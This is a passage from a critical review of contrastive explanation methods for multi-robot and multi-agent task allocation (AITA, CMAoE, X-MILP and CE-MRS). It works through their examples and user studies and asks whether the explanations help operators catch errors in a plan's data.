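AITA finds the responses by working backward. If the negotiation reached turn 4, Ann would work 3 hours, so at turn 3 she rejects an offer that would have her work 5. Bo would work 4 hours at turn 4, so at turn 2 he rejects an offer that would have him work 6. Both do better with the first offer than with anything that would follow, so they accept it.

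Game theorists call this method backward induction. It produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no one could lower their own cost at any point in the game by deciding differently while the others kept to their plans. AITA proposes the resulting allocation directly, so the real Ann and Bo never have to negotiate.

### An objection and its answer

If the members knew all the costs and could work through the whole game, they would see for themselves that they couldn't do better. But members know only their own costs and have to guess their colleagues'. Someone who underestimates how hard a colleague would find a task may think the colleague would accept it.

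People also can't consider every allocation. As one possible limit, Zahedi and colleagues assume that a member considers only allocations that move a single task to somebody else. With n members and m tasks, that leaves m(n − 1) alternatives. For four people and seven tasks, that is 21 of the 16,384 possible allocations.

The paper's example has two members, numbered 0 and 1, and five tasks. Each allocation is a string of five digits that shows who does each task in order. AITA proposes 01001, which gives member 1 tasks 2 and 5. Member 1 thinks task 5 is about as much work as the other four together, so she proposes a foil, 00001, in which she does only task 5. AITA responds with a negotiation tree that starts from her foil.

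| Step | Who offers | Allocation | Member 1's tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Member 1 | 00001 | 5 | Rejected |
| 2 | AITA | 00011 | 4 and 5 | Rejected |
| 3 | Member 0 | 01011 | 2, 4 and 5 | Accepted |

Member 1 would end up with her two original tasks and task 4. That is worse for her no matter how small the cost of task 4 is, so she can check the last comparison without knowing anything about her colleague. She can't check the two rejections this way, because they depend on costs other than her own.

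The threat of an extra task is also a little artificial. The tree leaves out the original allocation because AITA has already offered it and she has turned it down. In a real team, she could probably still go back to it. Her decision should depend on whether her proposal would really have failed.

### Why the software always has an answer

Zahedi and colleagues offer a proof that AITA can answer any such foil. There are finitely many allocations, so backward induction always returns one, even if it is the last one offered. Every member accepts that allocation, because it would not be an equilibrium if any of them could do better by refusing.

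Suppose AITA had no answer to some foil. The negotiation starting from that foil would then end in an allocation that everyone accepted and that cost the objector less than AITA's proposal. But AITA would have found that allocation when it simulated the negotiation, and would have proposed it instead. This is a contradiction, so AITA has an answer to every foil.

The proof is only a sketch, and it treats the two negotiations as one. The second starts with the objector's offer and omits the original allocation, which could change what people can hold out for. A full proof would have to show that these differences never help the objector.

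The argument relies on AITA having chosen an equilibrium allocation and on everyone acting rationally on their costs. AITA is also supposed to know the true costs, but the argument only requires it to use the same costs when it makes the plan and when it answers the foil. If those costs are wrong, the same reasoning implies that AITA will still have an answer for every objector, including one whose proposal is better.

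### What the participants rated

Zahedi and colleagues ran two studies asking people whether AITA's allocation seemed fair, meaning acceptable. The first had 38 engineering and computer science students, who played a sous-chef sharing three cooking tasks with a chef in one scenario and a senior student sharing five class project tasks with a junior one in the other. In the second study, 40 graduate students shared the three parts of writing a research paper with a colleague.

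Participants could call the allocation fair or pick another from a short list. They called it fair 84.2% of the time for the cooking, 86.4% for the class project and 55% for the paper. Most of those who objected picked the alternative that the model of limited reasoning had predicted.

In the first study, objectors rated three explanations. The "vacuous" one just asserted that the others wouldn't accept the proposal and that the team's performance would suffer. The "verbose" one listed every teammate's cost and the team's performance for all the allocations. The third was the negotiation tree. *‘Why didn’t you allocate this task to them?’* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2023), a shorter version of the paper, gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

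| Explanation | Understandable, cooking | Convincing, cooking | Understandable, class project | Convincing, class project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Full costs | 4.3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Negotiation tree | 4.5 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

People found the bare assertion easy to understand but not very convincing. The negotiation tree was the most convincing explanation for the class project, but it tied with the full costs for the cooking task.

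These averages come from very few people. The shares who objected work out to about six of the 38 for the cooking and five for the class project. The significant difference in how convincing the explanations were (p = 0.001) rests on only 27 ratings, nine for each explanation. The researchers also concluded that the three explanations were equally easy to understand, but they counted any difference of less than 1.5 points as equal, which is a wide margin on a 1-to-5 scale.

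In the second study, objectors saw only the tree. On average, they found it understandable and moderately convincing. Six of the 18 found it slightly convincing at best, and most of those six hadn't understood the cost calculations at each step, even though the problem had only three tasks and two people.

### Who objects

The answers of the 22 people who accepted AITA's division of work on the research paper are more informative about error detection. AITA had given them the introduction and the main contribution, and their colleague the literature review. Most overestimated how burdensome the literature review would be for the colleague, so they thought he would refuse any more work. They accepted the right allocation because of this mistake, and might well have accepted a wrong one for the same reason.

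Zahedi and colleagues found the same thing in simulations. They gave simulated members increasingly wrong beliefs about each other's costs and expected the explanations to get longer, but this happened only when members underestimated the costs. Members who overestimated them had no foil to propose, so there was nothing to explain. With random errors in both directions, the average length didn't rise.

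In this model, whether a team member objects depends on what she believes about her colleagues and how far ahead she can think. Zahedi and colleagues say that a member may suspect AITA of an inadvertent error, but in their setup AITA never makes mistakes, so any objection comes from the member's own misjudgment.

The simulations also suggest that the answers could become hard to read. With two people and five projects, the longest explanation had eight steps, out of a possible 31. With four people and four tasks, even a member who knew all her colleagues' costs would have to believe about 26 offers on average, roughly a tenth of the maximum of 256.

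### When the costs are wrong

In the example with five tasks, member 0 might learn a much quicker way to do task 2 without anyone updating AITA. Member 1, who works beside him, notices and proposes that he take the task. Her proposal may now be better for the team, but AITA computes the tree from his old cost, so the tree still shows a rejection and ends with her doing an extra task. This is the same specification error as the outdated no-fly zone, and the answer is probably more persuasive than "5 minutes more" because it shows her ending up worse off if she insists.

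Schneider and colleagues point out that AITA, unlike their own system, assumes that its plan is the best one.

The user studies can't show how often people would catch such an error, because every allocation in them was correct by AITA's own calculation. The ratings could even favour the explanation that makes the error harder to catch. A list of full costs would at least show member 1 the outdated figure, although she would have to find it among the costs for 32 allocations. The tree in the paper's example shows her who would offer what and that others would refuse, but not the figure behind each refusal. If a study scored explanations by how convincing they were, the tree would probably score higher whether or not the figure was right.

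Zahedi and colleagues reply in a footnote that their methods also work when AITA doesn't know all the costs, because the proposed allocation and its explanation start a conversation that brings out preferences nobody had specified. They plan to study this in future work.

A simulated negotiation is a reasonable reply for a team of people, because the tree predicts what a particular colleague would refuse, and he can correct the prediction. If member 1 shows the tree to member 0, he can tell her that he would happily do task 2, and AITA could then solve the problem again with the new cost. However, she has to doubt the tree enough to show it to him, and she is less likely to do that if she finds it convincing.

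With drones, there is no colleague to ask, and the operator may not want a negotiated plan. Suppose Ann gets faster at task 2 and needs half an hour instead of 3. The quickest plan is now for her to do both tasks, which would take 2.5 hours. But she can reject every offer until the only allocation left gives task 1 to Bo and task 2 to her. Bo then works for 4 hours and Ann for half an hour, a total of 4.5 hours, up from 4 before she got faster. AITA would propose this plan because both would eventually accept it. That may be sensible for colleagues who have to keep working together, or for drones that belong to separate rescue agencies, but an operator who owns both drones would send the faster one to do both tasks.

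## CMAoE, which solves the operator's alternative and shows the difference

An operator who owns all the drones wants to know how her alternative would change the whole plan, so a simulated negotiation between the drones wouldn't help her. CMAoE works out the change by adding her alternative to the problem as a constraint and solving it again. *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023; revised 2024) presents it as a general method for problems in which one program decides for several agents, such as nurse rostering, delivery routing and task allocation.

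CMAoE takes its re-solving from Krarup and colleagues and adds a preference for foil plans that stay close to the original. Zehtabi and colleagues argue that a foil plan that rearranges everything may not be plausible in practice, and that a long list of changes could frustrate the person who asked.

### From question to foil plan

CMAoE answers questions of the form "why does the plan not satisfy P?", where P could be "drone A does task 1". The solver represents a plan as a set of ones and zeros, one for each pair of drone and task, with a 1 if the drone does the task. Let x be the value for a pair in the original plan and x′ its value in the foil plan. CMAoE first adds P as a constraint, so x′ must be 1 for drone A and task 1. For every pair, it then adds a variable z with three conditions:

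x′ − x ≤ z,  x − x′ ≤ z,  z ≥ 0

If the pair stays the same, z can be 0. If the drone gains or loses the task, one of the first two conditions forces z up to 1. The solver has a reason to keep each z as small as possible, so the sum of the z's is the number of changes. It then looks for the plan that minimises

α · f(x′) + β · Σz

Here f is the cost of the plan, such as total flying time, and α and β are the weights on that cost and on the number of changes. If the goal is to maximise a value instead, the solver maximises α times the value minus β times the number of changes.

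In the two-drone table, forcing A to do task 1 leaves only one possible plan, with B on task 2, so the weights α and β don't affect which plan the solver chooses. All four values change and the total rises from 11 minutes to 16, so the solver's score is 16α + 4β.

CMAoE can explain the result in two ways. The short explanation gives only the difference in quality, which is 5 minutes. The full one lists what each agent gains and loses.

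| | Takes on | Gives up | Change in flying time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | Task 1 (4 min) | Task 2 (5 min) | −1 min |
| Drone B | Task 2 (12 min) | Task 1 (6 min) | +6 min |

An operator who knows that the no-fly zone is gone can tell from the full explanation that the 12-minute figure is outdated, but not from the short one. The full explanation also covers the effect on the other robots, as Brandao and colleagues' experts wanted.

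### Few changes or the best foil plan

With more drones, the solver has to choose between foil plans, and the weights begin to affect its choice. Suppose we add a third drone and a third task, and each drone still takes one task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 min | 5 min | 9 min |
| Drone B | 6 min | 12 min | 7 min |
| Drone C | 8 min | 6 min | 5 min |

The best plan sends A to task 2, B to task 1 and C to task 3, and takes 16 minutes. The operator again asks why A isn't doing task 1. Two foil plans would satisfy her.

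| Foil plan | Total time | Changes | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B swap, C stays on task 3 | 21 min | 4 | 5 min longer |
| A takes task 1, B task 3 and C task 2 | 17 min | 6 | 1 min longer |

The solver picks the first if β is more than twice α and the second if β is less than twice α. At exactly twice, they tie. If it picks the first, the operator learns that her idea would add 5 minutes, when it could add only 1. She might want A on task 1 for a reason the allocator doesn't account for, perhaps a better camera, and think it worth 2 extra minutes but not 5. She would then give up a good idea because CMAoE compared the original with a needlessly bad alternative.

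Preferring foil plans with few changes can also hide a solver failure. Suppose the solver stops too early and proposes the 17-minute plan, and the operator asks why A isn't doing task 2. The foil plan with the fewest changes swaps A and C and takes 20 minutes, so the proposal looks sound. But the best foil plan takes 16 minutes, which shows that the proposal wasn't optimal.

Always choosing the best foil plan also has a drawback. If B's 12 minutes for task 2 should be 6, the plan in which A and B swap takes only 15 minutes and beats the original. The explanation with few changes would at least show the 12, but the one based on the 17-minute plan wouldn't, because the 12-minute estimate leads the solver to avoid giving B task 2. Overestimated times tend to stay out of both the original plan and the best foil plan, so the operator may never see them.

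Showing both foil plans would address much of this but make the answer longer. A forced problem often has several equally good solutions, and in related future work Zehtabi and colleagues would like to let people choose from a varied set of them.

### The computational tests

Zehtabi and colleagues tested CMAoE on four kinds of problem: choosing what to put in a shared storage room, allocating tasks to agents with limited workloads, seating wedding guests, and routing vehicles. For each problem size, they generated ten random examples and asked ten questions about each, such as why a particular item was left out. They compared a version that prioritizes quality with one that prioritizes making few changes.

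Generating an explanation took longer than solving the original problem in storage and task allocation, but less time in seating and routing. The two times usually differed by less than a factor of ten, even with 1,000 tasks, so an operator who can wait for a plan can probably wait for an explanation. However, the routing problems had only 8 to 12 stops.

| Out of 100 questions on the smaller problems | Both versions gave the same quality and length | Both were within 30% of each other |
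|---|---|---|
| Storage | 67 | 77 |
| Task allocation | 30 | 30 |
| Wedding seating | 39 | 49 |
| Vehicle routing | 9 | 33 |

In Zehtabi and colleagues' results, the two versions came within 30% of each other on 189 of 400 questions in total. That is less than half, so it only weakly supports their conclusion that in most cases there are no big differences between the versions. The versions agreed least on task allocation and routing, the two problems most like sending out drones, so the choice of weights in a multi-robot allocator will often change what the operator sees.

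### When there is no foil plan to show

CMAoE assumes that forcing P always leaves a problem the solver can solve. An operator might well ask for something impossible, such as sending a drone with no stretcher to carry a casualty, which would leave no foil plan to compare. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) handles this case with X-MILP, a method that looks for reasons instead of a new plan. X-MILP adds the operator's demand to the problem, along with a requirement that the result be at least as good as the original. If no plan satisfies both the problem and these additions, it finds a set of conflicting constraints in which removing any one would end the conflict. It presents these constraints as a graph, with a short text for each.

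For the two drones, the conflict would be that A must do task 1, A can do only one task, somebody must do task 2, and the total can't exceed 11 minutes. This is closer to a cause than "5 minutes more". But B's 12 minutes are only implicit in the limit on the total, so the operator sees them only if the designer included them in the text describing that limit. Lera-Leri and colleagues, citing Miller's survey, consider numerical comparisons undesirable in explanations. That may be right for readers who want to understand a plan, but an operator checking for a mistyped speed needs the number.

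A follow-up, *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026), gave the graph to a language model and had it write the answer. In project scheduling and degree planning, the model's answers contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors than those it wrote without the graph. Without such help, a language model may write that the user's alternative is impossible when it isn't, which could lead an operator to drop a correct objection.

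### The students who got a bad deal

In CMAoE's first user study, 207 computer science students each played the role of someone affected by an allocation, in two or three of the four kinds of problem. The researchers made the results very unfavourable to the participants so that they would have a reason to complain.

In the storage problem, for example, the participant was Tal, one of seven people sharing a room with 55 units of space. The plan had room for Tal's computer and fan but not for the bed. Participants rated their satisfaction with the allocation and their desire to complain, both from 1 to 5. They then read a ready-made question, "Why is my bed not included in the optimal solution?", followed by one of three answers:

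- The baseline was "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated".
- The short explanation was "Total utility would decrease", without the amount.
- The full explanation gave the loss as 13 and listed the changes. Tal's bed was worth 4, but to make room for it, seven items worth 17 to their owners would have to go.

Participants then rated the allocation again. CMAoE prioritized quality when generating the explanations, so it didn't compare the original with a needlessly bad foil plan. These are the average ratings for the task allocation problem.

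| | Ratings | Satisfaction | Desire to complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 84 | 1.79 | 3.82 |
| After the baseline | 30 | 1.63 | 4.00 |
| After the short explanation | 27 | 2.70 | 2.67 |
| After the full explanation | 27 | 2.59 | 2.89 |

Both real explanations made people more satisfied and less inclined to complain, but the apology did neither. For task allocation, the overall effect of explanation type was just short of significant (p = .08 for satisfaction and .07 for complaints), although follow-up comparisons favoured both explanations over the baseline. The effect on satisfaction was clearer in the other three problems. Average satisfaction stayed below the midpoint of the scale in all four, as one would expect of people who had lost out.

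The short explanation did as well as the full one for task allocation, which is a little worrying. If a plan is the only optimal one, "Total utility would decrease" is true of every alternative, so the software could print it in reply to any question without solving anything. It would print the same words even if someone had entered the wrong workload for an agent. Participants in the AITA study found a similarly bare assertion unconvincing, but they could compare it with two better explanations. The students in this study saw only one explanation for each problem, as an operator normally would.

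People did value detail in the harder problems. In vehicle routing, they rated their satisfaction with the explanation itself at 3.63 for the full version and 2.87 for the short one, while in task allocation the ratings were 3.00 and 2.92. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) seems to find the opposite, since the 130 people who compared explanations of a meeting schedule tended to favour the shorter ones. But length in that study meant the number of people's preferences cited in support of the schedule, so even the shorter explanations gave some reasons. Together, the results may mean that people want reasons, but only as many as they need.

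### Whether the students should have been satisfied

Every allocation in the study was optimal by construction, so any student who stopped wanting to complain after reading the explanation was right to accept the plan, though not necessarily for a good reason. For the same reason, the study can't show whether the explanations would also have calmed people with a valid complaint. Schneider and colleagues later used CMAoE as a baseline when they tested whether explanations help people find errors.

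The students were also in a different position from an operator. Tal wants space for a bed and has to decide whether the result is tolerable, while an operator has no personal stake in the plan and has to decide whether it is good for everyone. It isn't obvious which of them an explanation would sway more. Someone who has lost out has a motive to look for mistakes, while an operator with a queue of plans to approve may readily accept an explanation in order to move on.

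A complaint from someone affected can reveal an error, though. A nurse who asks why she has a fourth night shift may know that the roster has her contract wrong. An explanation that persuades her not to complain saves everybody time if the roster is correct, but if it's wrong, the explanation removes one of the few chances to correct it.

### What would have to be different

The second study compared CMAoE with a counterfactual method that Korikov and Beck published in 2021. A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have to change for the person to get the result they wanted. The 40 participants were computer science students or graduates. They rated explanations for both storage and wedding seating, again after unfavourable results.

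For storage, the average desire to complain fell from 4.42 to 3.05 with CMAoE and to 3.81 with the counterfactual method, a significant difference. For seating, it fell to about 2.6 with both. Zehtabi and colleagues also report that CMAoE raised satisfaction with the allocation more than the counterfactual method did, but their detailed analysis showed no significant difference between the methods on this measure for either problem, and satisfaction didn't rise at all for seating.

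Participants also rated whether the explanations showed them how reliable the optimisation model was. For storage, CMAoE scored 3.16 out of 5 and the counterfactual method scored 2.05. CMAoE's higher score may not be warranted, because its explanation relies on the same inputs as the plan.

Zehtabi and colleagues left vehicle routing out of this comparison because a counterfactual explanation would suggest changing the distances between points on the map, which nobody can do. This objection is sensible for a driver who wants a better route, but an operator could use the same explanation to check the distances on the map, just as she could use the 7-minute threshold in the two-drone example to question B's flying time.

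## CE-MRS, which tests whether explanations help operators repair a plan

Schneider and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology gave participants plans based on wrong data and counted how many errors people corrected, whereas the students in the first CMAoE user study had no errors to find. One group received explanations from CMAoE and the other from the researchers' own method, CE-MRS (Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Robot Systems). People in the CE-MRS group fixed about twice as many errors but usually left some in the data. Both groups were poor at judging whether the data were now right.

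*IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* accepted the paper in September 2024, according to the website of Sonia Chernova's research group, RAIL Lab. The site lists no follow-up study, but its latest news item is from February 2025.

### Four kinds of input

CE-MRS works with allocators that take four kinds of data from the people who set them up:

- Q, the robot trait matrix, records what each robot has, such as a stretcher or a certain carrying capacity.
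- Y*, the task requirement matrix, records what each task needs, using the same list of traits.
- φ is the list of the robots' speeds.
- T, the task network, records which tasks must be complete before others can start.

In the study, the robots were a dump truck, two fire trucks and an ambulance, with these traits.

| | Dump truck | Fire truck | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying capacity | 5,000 lb | 1,500 lb | 2,500 lb |
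| Stretcher | No | No | Yes |
| Robotic arm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forklift | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speed | 4 m/s | 7 m/s | 8 m/s |

They had seven tasks. Clearing one large pile of debris needed a forklift and a capacity of 4,200 pounds, and clearing two small piles needed a forklift, a robotic arm and a capacity of 500 to 1,200 pounds. Setting up a camp needed an arm and 2,000 pounds, and defusing a bomb needed only an arm. Two casualties needed a stretcher, and nobody could rescue them until the camp was ready.

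A planner called ITAGS turns these data into a plan. Neville, Messing and colleagues describe it in *An Interleaved Approach to Trait-Based Task Allocation and Scheduling* (2021). It works on the allocation, schedule and routes together, and in simulated emergencies it consistently did better than a method that handled them one after another. Two rules of thumb guide its search, one rating the allocation and the other rating the time the schedule and routes would take.

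With the correct data, only the ambulance can rescue casualties, and only the dump truck can clear the large debris. If each task goes to a single vehicle that meets all its requirements, there are 12 possible allocations, compared with 16,384 if every robot could do every task. (ITAGS can also send several robots to one task, which adds more.) An operator who knows the vehicles could therefore reject some bad plans, such as one that sends the dump truck alone to a casualty, without any explanation. But she couldn't detect a data error by looking at the plan if the error left the plan unchanged.

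### The operator's own allocation

An operator using CE-MRS asks why a certain robot isn't doing a certain task, and can ask several such questions at once. Together, her questions define an alternative allocation. CE-MRS passes this allocation to the planner's scheduler, then the new schedule to the route planner, to produce the foil plan.

CMAoE looks for a good allocation that includes what the operator asked for, while CE-MRS uses the allocation she proposed and works out only its schedule and routes. In the example with three drones and three tasks, an operator who swaps A and B would get the 21-minute plan from CE-MRS. She would learn about the 17-minute plan only if she thought of sending B to task 3 and C to task 2. Because CE-MRS keeps her allocation, though, it can't avoid an assignment because of a wrong number. If B's 12 minutes for task 2 are outdated and she sends B there, the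 foil plan includes the 12 minutes.

CE-MRS also handles requests that the planner classifies as impossible, for any of three reasons: a robot lacks a trait that the task needs, the plan would do tasks in a forbidden order, or there is no valid route. These explanations can help operators find errors in the planner's data. Suppose the data omit the ambulance's stretcher, and the operator asks why the ambulance isn't rescuing a casualty. CE-MRS would reply that the ambulance lacks a required trait, and anyone who knows that it has a stretcher would see that the data are wrong.

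In the formal definition, the operator's plan is either impossible, or possible but no better than the system's plan. The definition leaves out the case where her plan is better, because Schneider and colleagues treat the system's plan as the best one for the data it received. That is a fairly strong assumption about a search that has to balance two rules of thumb. If the operator did find a better plan, CE-MRS could presumably still show this, because its text can report that something takes less time as well as more.

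### What goes into the text

CE-MRS first lists every task that has moved from one robot to another. It then calculates the percentage differences in the makespan, the time for each task and the time each robot needs for its own tasks. With four robots and seven tasks, that makes 12 differences, and the text includes only those above a threshold of 10%.

Schneider and colleagues chose this threshold by simulating many operators' requests with different thresholds and finding the point where the rate of change fell sharply. They note that they set it for one domain and that future work should look for more general ways to filter the differences. In a 45-minute plan, the filter would leave out a 4-minute increase, which could matter to a casualty.

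The filter doesn't apply to changes in the allocation. For each change, a template produces a sentence that names the task and the two robots, followed by the task's requirements and each robot's traits. When the task takes much longer with one robot than with the other, the text also gives their speeds as a possible reason. Unlike CMAoE, these explanations show the operator some of the data behind the plan.

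### An ambulance at 40 metres per second

In one of the paper's examples, someone has entered the wrong speed for the ambulance. The system's plan sends the ambulance to debris pile D1, and the operator proposes sending the dump truck instead. The two methods produce the following explanations.

| | CMAoE | CE-MRS |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 16.71 minutes longer | Rises from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes |
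| Dump truck | "Decrease": D3 (11.07 min); "Increase": D1 and D2 (24.55 min) | Takes 32% more time |
| D1 | Grouped with D2 under "Increase", with no figure of its own | Takes 154% more time, with the ambulance at 40 m/s and the dump truck at 4 m/s |
| Traits and requirements | Not shown | Shown for both vehicles and for D1 |

Forty metres per second is 144 km/h, which is five times the ambulance's correct speed and high for a disaster area. An operator reading the CE-MRS text only has to notice that number. With CMAoE, she would need to know the distances and work out from the times in minutes that the ambulance was moving too fast.

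Correcting the speed might not change the allocation, because the ambulance would still be twice as fast as the dump truck. But it would change the plan's timings, which matter to anyone who has arranged to meet the ambulance.

The percentages are less helpful than the speeds. An increase from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes is 39%, not 32%. The software may have divided the difference by the average of the two times, which gives roughly 32%. If it calculated the 154% the same way, the dump truck would take nearly eight times as long as the ambulance, but an ordinary reader would take "154% more" to mean about two and a half times as long. Someone who knows that the ambulance should be about twice as fast could find two and a half times plausible and miss the clue.

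The methods differ more on errors in traits and requirements. In the paper's examples, CMAoE outputs only "Error in foil. Cannot Run". CE-MRS prints the ambulance's traits as [2500, 1, 1], where the numbers apparently stand for carrying capacity, stretcher and forklift. The last 1 is wrong because the ambulance has no forklift. In another example, CE-MRS prints D1's requirements as [600, 1, 1], which would mean the debris needs a stretcher.

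These errors are easy to see once pointed out, but to find them an operator has to read a row of digits and remember what each one means. The wording can also mislead her. In the stretcher example, the text says the ambulance and the dump truck "can work" D1, although neither has both of the traits D1 supposedly needs. The sentence could be true only if the two vehicles did the job together, but the template is meant to compare them.

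Even the speed example seems to contain a second error. It gives D1's requirements as [600, 0, 0], with no forklift, although the study lists a forklift as a requirement for small debris. The paper mentions only the speed error.

### What the text leaves out

The operator sees a task's requirements only if she moves that task to another robot. If she asks about D1, she won't see any mistake in the requirements for the bomb. She could move all seven tasks in one request, but she would get a much longer text and probably an impossible plan.

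The outdated no-fly zone in the two-drone example would also be difficult to find this way. CE-MRS would report that task 2 takes much longer with B and give the speeds of A and B as a possible reason, but the real cause is on the map. If both drones have the same speed, an attentive operator might rule out speed and look at the route. If B is slower, she would get a plausible reason from the text that is wrong, or at least incomplete.

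CE-MRS treats four inputs as possible sources of error, including the task network but not the map or the mission's priorities. The study didn't include any errors in the task network, so there is no evidence on whether the method helps people notice that two tasks are in the wrong order.

### Six rescue plans

Schneider and colleagues recruited 22 people from a US university and paid each $15 for a session of 60 to 90 minutes. They randomly assigned 11 to CE-MRS and 11 to CMAoE. The paper's gender breakdown adds up to 27 people (17 men, 9 women and one who didn't say), which is probably a reporting mistake, since the percentages in the results fit 11 people per group.

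Participants first had a tutorial on the robots and tasks, a walk-through of the explanations, a five-question test and two practice scenarios. Everyone then worked through the same six scenarios in random order, without being told how many errors each contained. Two scenarios had no errors, and the other four had five each.

| Scenario | Errors in robot traits | Errors in task requirements | Errors in speeds |
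|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 2 |

In each scenario, participants first saw the plan without an explanation and said whether it was sound. If they thought it was, they could move on to the next scenario. Those who suspected errors could try other allocations, read the explanations and correct the data. They then said either that the plan was now correct or that it still had errors they didn't know how to fix.

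The interface made participants change one value at a time, to discourage them from retyping all the data. This precaution makes sense only if they knew the correct values or could look them up. The four robots and seven tasks had four traits each, which together with four speeds makes 48 values. Someone with a correct list could check all of them without any explanation.

An organisation with such a list could have software make the comparison. Explanations are more useful when no list exists and the operator has only general knowledge, for example that ambulances don't carry forklifts. Errors were probably easier to recognise in the study than they would be in that situation, because participants had just learned the right values.

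### How many errors people fixed

| | CE-MRS | CMAoE |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the original plan, before any explanation | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Errors resolved | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Average number of needless corrections | 1.33 | 5.24 |
| Scenarios that ended with at least one error | 75% | 100% |
| Right about the final state | 18.2% | 22.7% |

In a scenario with five errors, people using CE-MRS resolved about three on average, and people using CMAoE resolved about one and a half. The difference was significant for robot traits (p < 0.001) and task requirements (p < 0.01). People using CE-MRS also made fewer needless corrections, so CE-MRS seems to have reduced guesswork. Needless corrections varied widely in the CMAoE group (standard deviation 5.63), so a few people who changed many values may have raised that group's average.

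The two groups did about equally well on speed errors. With only two such errors per person, the study could easily have missed a real difference. But speed errors are also the kind for which CMAoE could give a proper answer in the paper's examples, instead of failing to run.

CMAoE was a weak baseline for testing plan repair because Zehtabi and colleagues designed it to show people what they would lose by choosing their alternative, not to help them correct the data. Schneider and colleagues chose it as the closest existing method that could answer questions about allocation. They left out AITA, which works only with its own task allocation method.

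Since CE-MRS showed the inputs and CMAoE didn't, we can't tell from the study whether the contrast with a foil plan helped at all. Perhaps people would have done just as well if the software had printed the traits and requirements next to the original plan. A third group with only the data and the editing tools would have tested this.

Such a group matters because explanations don't always help. In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) compared giving explanations with giving none, for software agents that act on stated beliefs, desires and intentions. Winikoff found some evidence that contrastive answers increased trust and confidence in the system's correctness. But explanations had no clear benefit overall, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. Those agents weren't allocating tasks to robots, so the result may not carry over, but it is still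 a reason not to assume that people did better with CMAoE than they would have without it.

Wrong first judgements may also have contributed to the gap in repairs, because anyone who declared a flawed plan sound could move on and leave all five errors in place. Each group had 11 people who judged six scenarios, for a total of 66 first judgements. The CE-MRS group got 15 wrong and the CMAoE group got 20 wrong. If people accepted a flawed plan in all five of the extra cases, that would account for 25 of the roughly 73 additional errors that the CMAoE group left unresolved. The paper doesn't report how many of the wrong judgements were about flawed plans.

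The study did not measure whether the repaired plans were faster, although the abstract says that CE-MRS significantly improved the robot team's performance. The six measures cover errors in the data, the corrections people made and whether people judged the data correctly. Fixing more errors would usually improve the plan, but some errors have no effect. If someone enters the dump truck's capacity as 4,800 pounds instead of 5,000, the plan stays the same because the truck can still lift the large debris.

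### Could people spot a bad plan unaided?

Schneider and colleagues measured the first judgement because people are likely to ask for an explanation only if they can already tell something looks wrong. The experts Brandao and colleagues interviewed had raised the same problem.

Four of the six plans rested on wrong data, so someone who called every plan unsound without looking would have scored 66.7%. The CE-MRS group scored 77.3%, seven more correct judgements out of 66, and the CMAoE group scored 69.7%, only two more. The groups had not yet seen any explanations for these plans, so the difference between their scores doesn't show which explanation was better.

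The overall scores also don't show how many flawed plans people caught. The CE-MRS group judged 66 plans, 44 flawed and 22 sound, and got 51 right. It could have accepted all 22 sound plans and caught 29 of the flawed ones, or caught all 44 flawed plans and accepted only 7 of the sound ones. So it caught between 66% and 100% of the flawed plans, and the CMAoE group caught between 55% and 100%.

### Knowing when to stop

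After repairing the plans, people correctly judged whether any errors remained only 18.2% of the time with CE-MRS and 22.7% with CMAoE. Schneider and colleagues conclude that neither explanation helped people judge whether a plan was correct.

The 77.3% for the first judgement and the 18.2% for the second measure different things. People first judged a plan with either no errors or five. By the second judgement, they had removed the errors they could find, and those that remained were presumably the harder ones. Someone who fixes four of five errors and then declares the plan correct counts as wrong, even though the plan may be much better. Because nobody made repairs without explanations, we can't tell from the study whether explanations made the final judgement better or worse.

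The scoring was also strict. An answer of "correct" counted as right only if every value matched the true data, so even a harmless error in the dump truck's capacity would make that answer wrong.

Even so, the final judgements are very poor. The paper doesn't state how many there were, but the total may be 44, the number of scenarios in each group that began with errors, because the percentages fit 8 and 10 correct answers out of 44.

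| Final judgements, assuming 44 per group | CE-MRS | CMAoE |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with errors left | 33 | 44 |
| Scenarios with no errors left | 11 | 0 |
| Right final judgements | 8 | 10 |
| Right if people had always said that errors remained | 33 | 44 |
| Right if people had always said that the plan was correct | 11 | 0 |

Every scenario in the CMAoE group ended with errors, so all 34 wrong answers came from people who believed a flawed plan was correct. In the CE-MRS group, at most 11 of the 36 wrong answers came from people who doubted a correct plan. The other 25 or more came from people who believed a flawed plan was correct, so people misjudged at least three-quarters of that group's 33 flawed plans. At least three times, someone in this group had fixed every error and still thought some remained.

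Some of these people may have accepted the plan at the start and never tried to repair it. But the CE-MRS group made only 15 wrong first judgements, so in at least 10 cases people recognised that the plan was unsound and began to correct it, but stopped too early. The same calculation gives at least 14 such cases for the CMAoE group.

A contrastive explanation does little to help people decide when to stop looking for errors. They ask about whatever looks odd, and each repair can make the plan look less odd. Once the ambulance travels at a sensible speed and the dump truck no longer goes to casualties, they may see nothing left to ask about, even if the bomb's requirements are still wrong. Finding several errors might even make them think they have searched thoroughly, although participants weren't asked why they stopped.

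A list of the values the operator hasn't yet checked might help. If she had seen the requirements for only three of the seven tasks, she would know that the other four might contain mistakes. The list wouldn't prove that the values she had seen were right, and the study didn't test anything like it.

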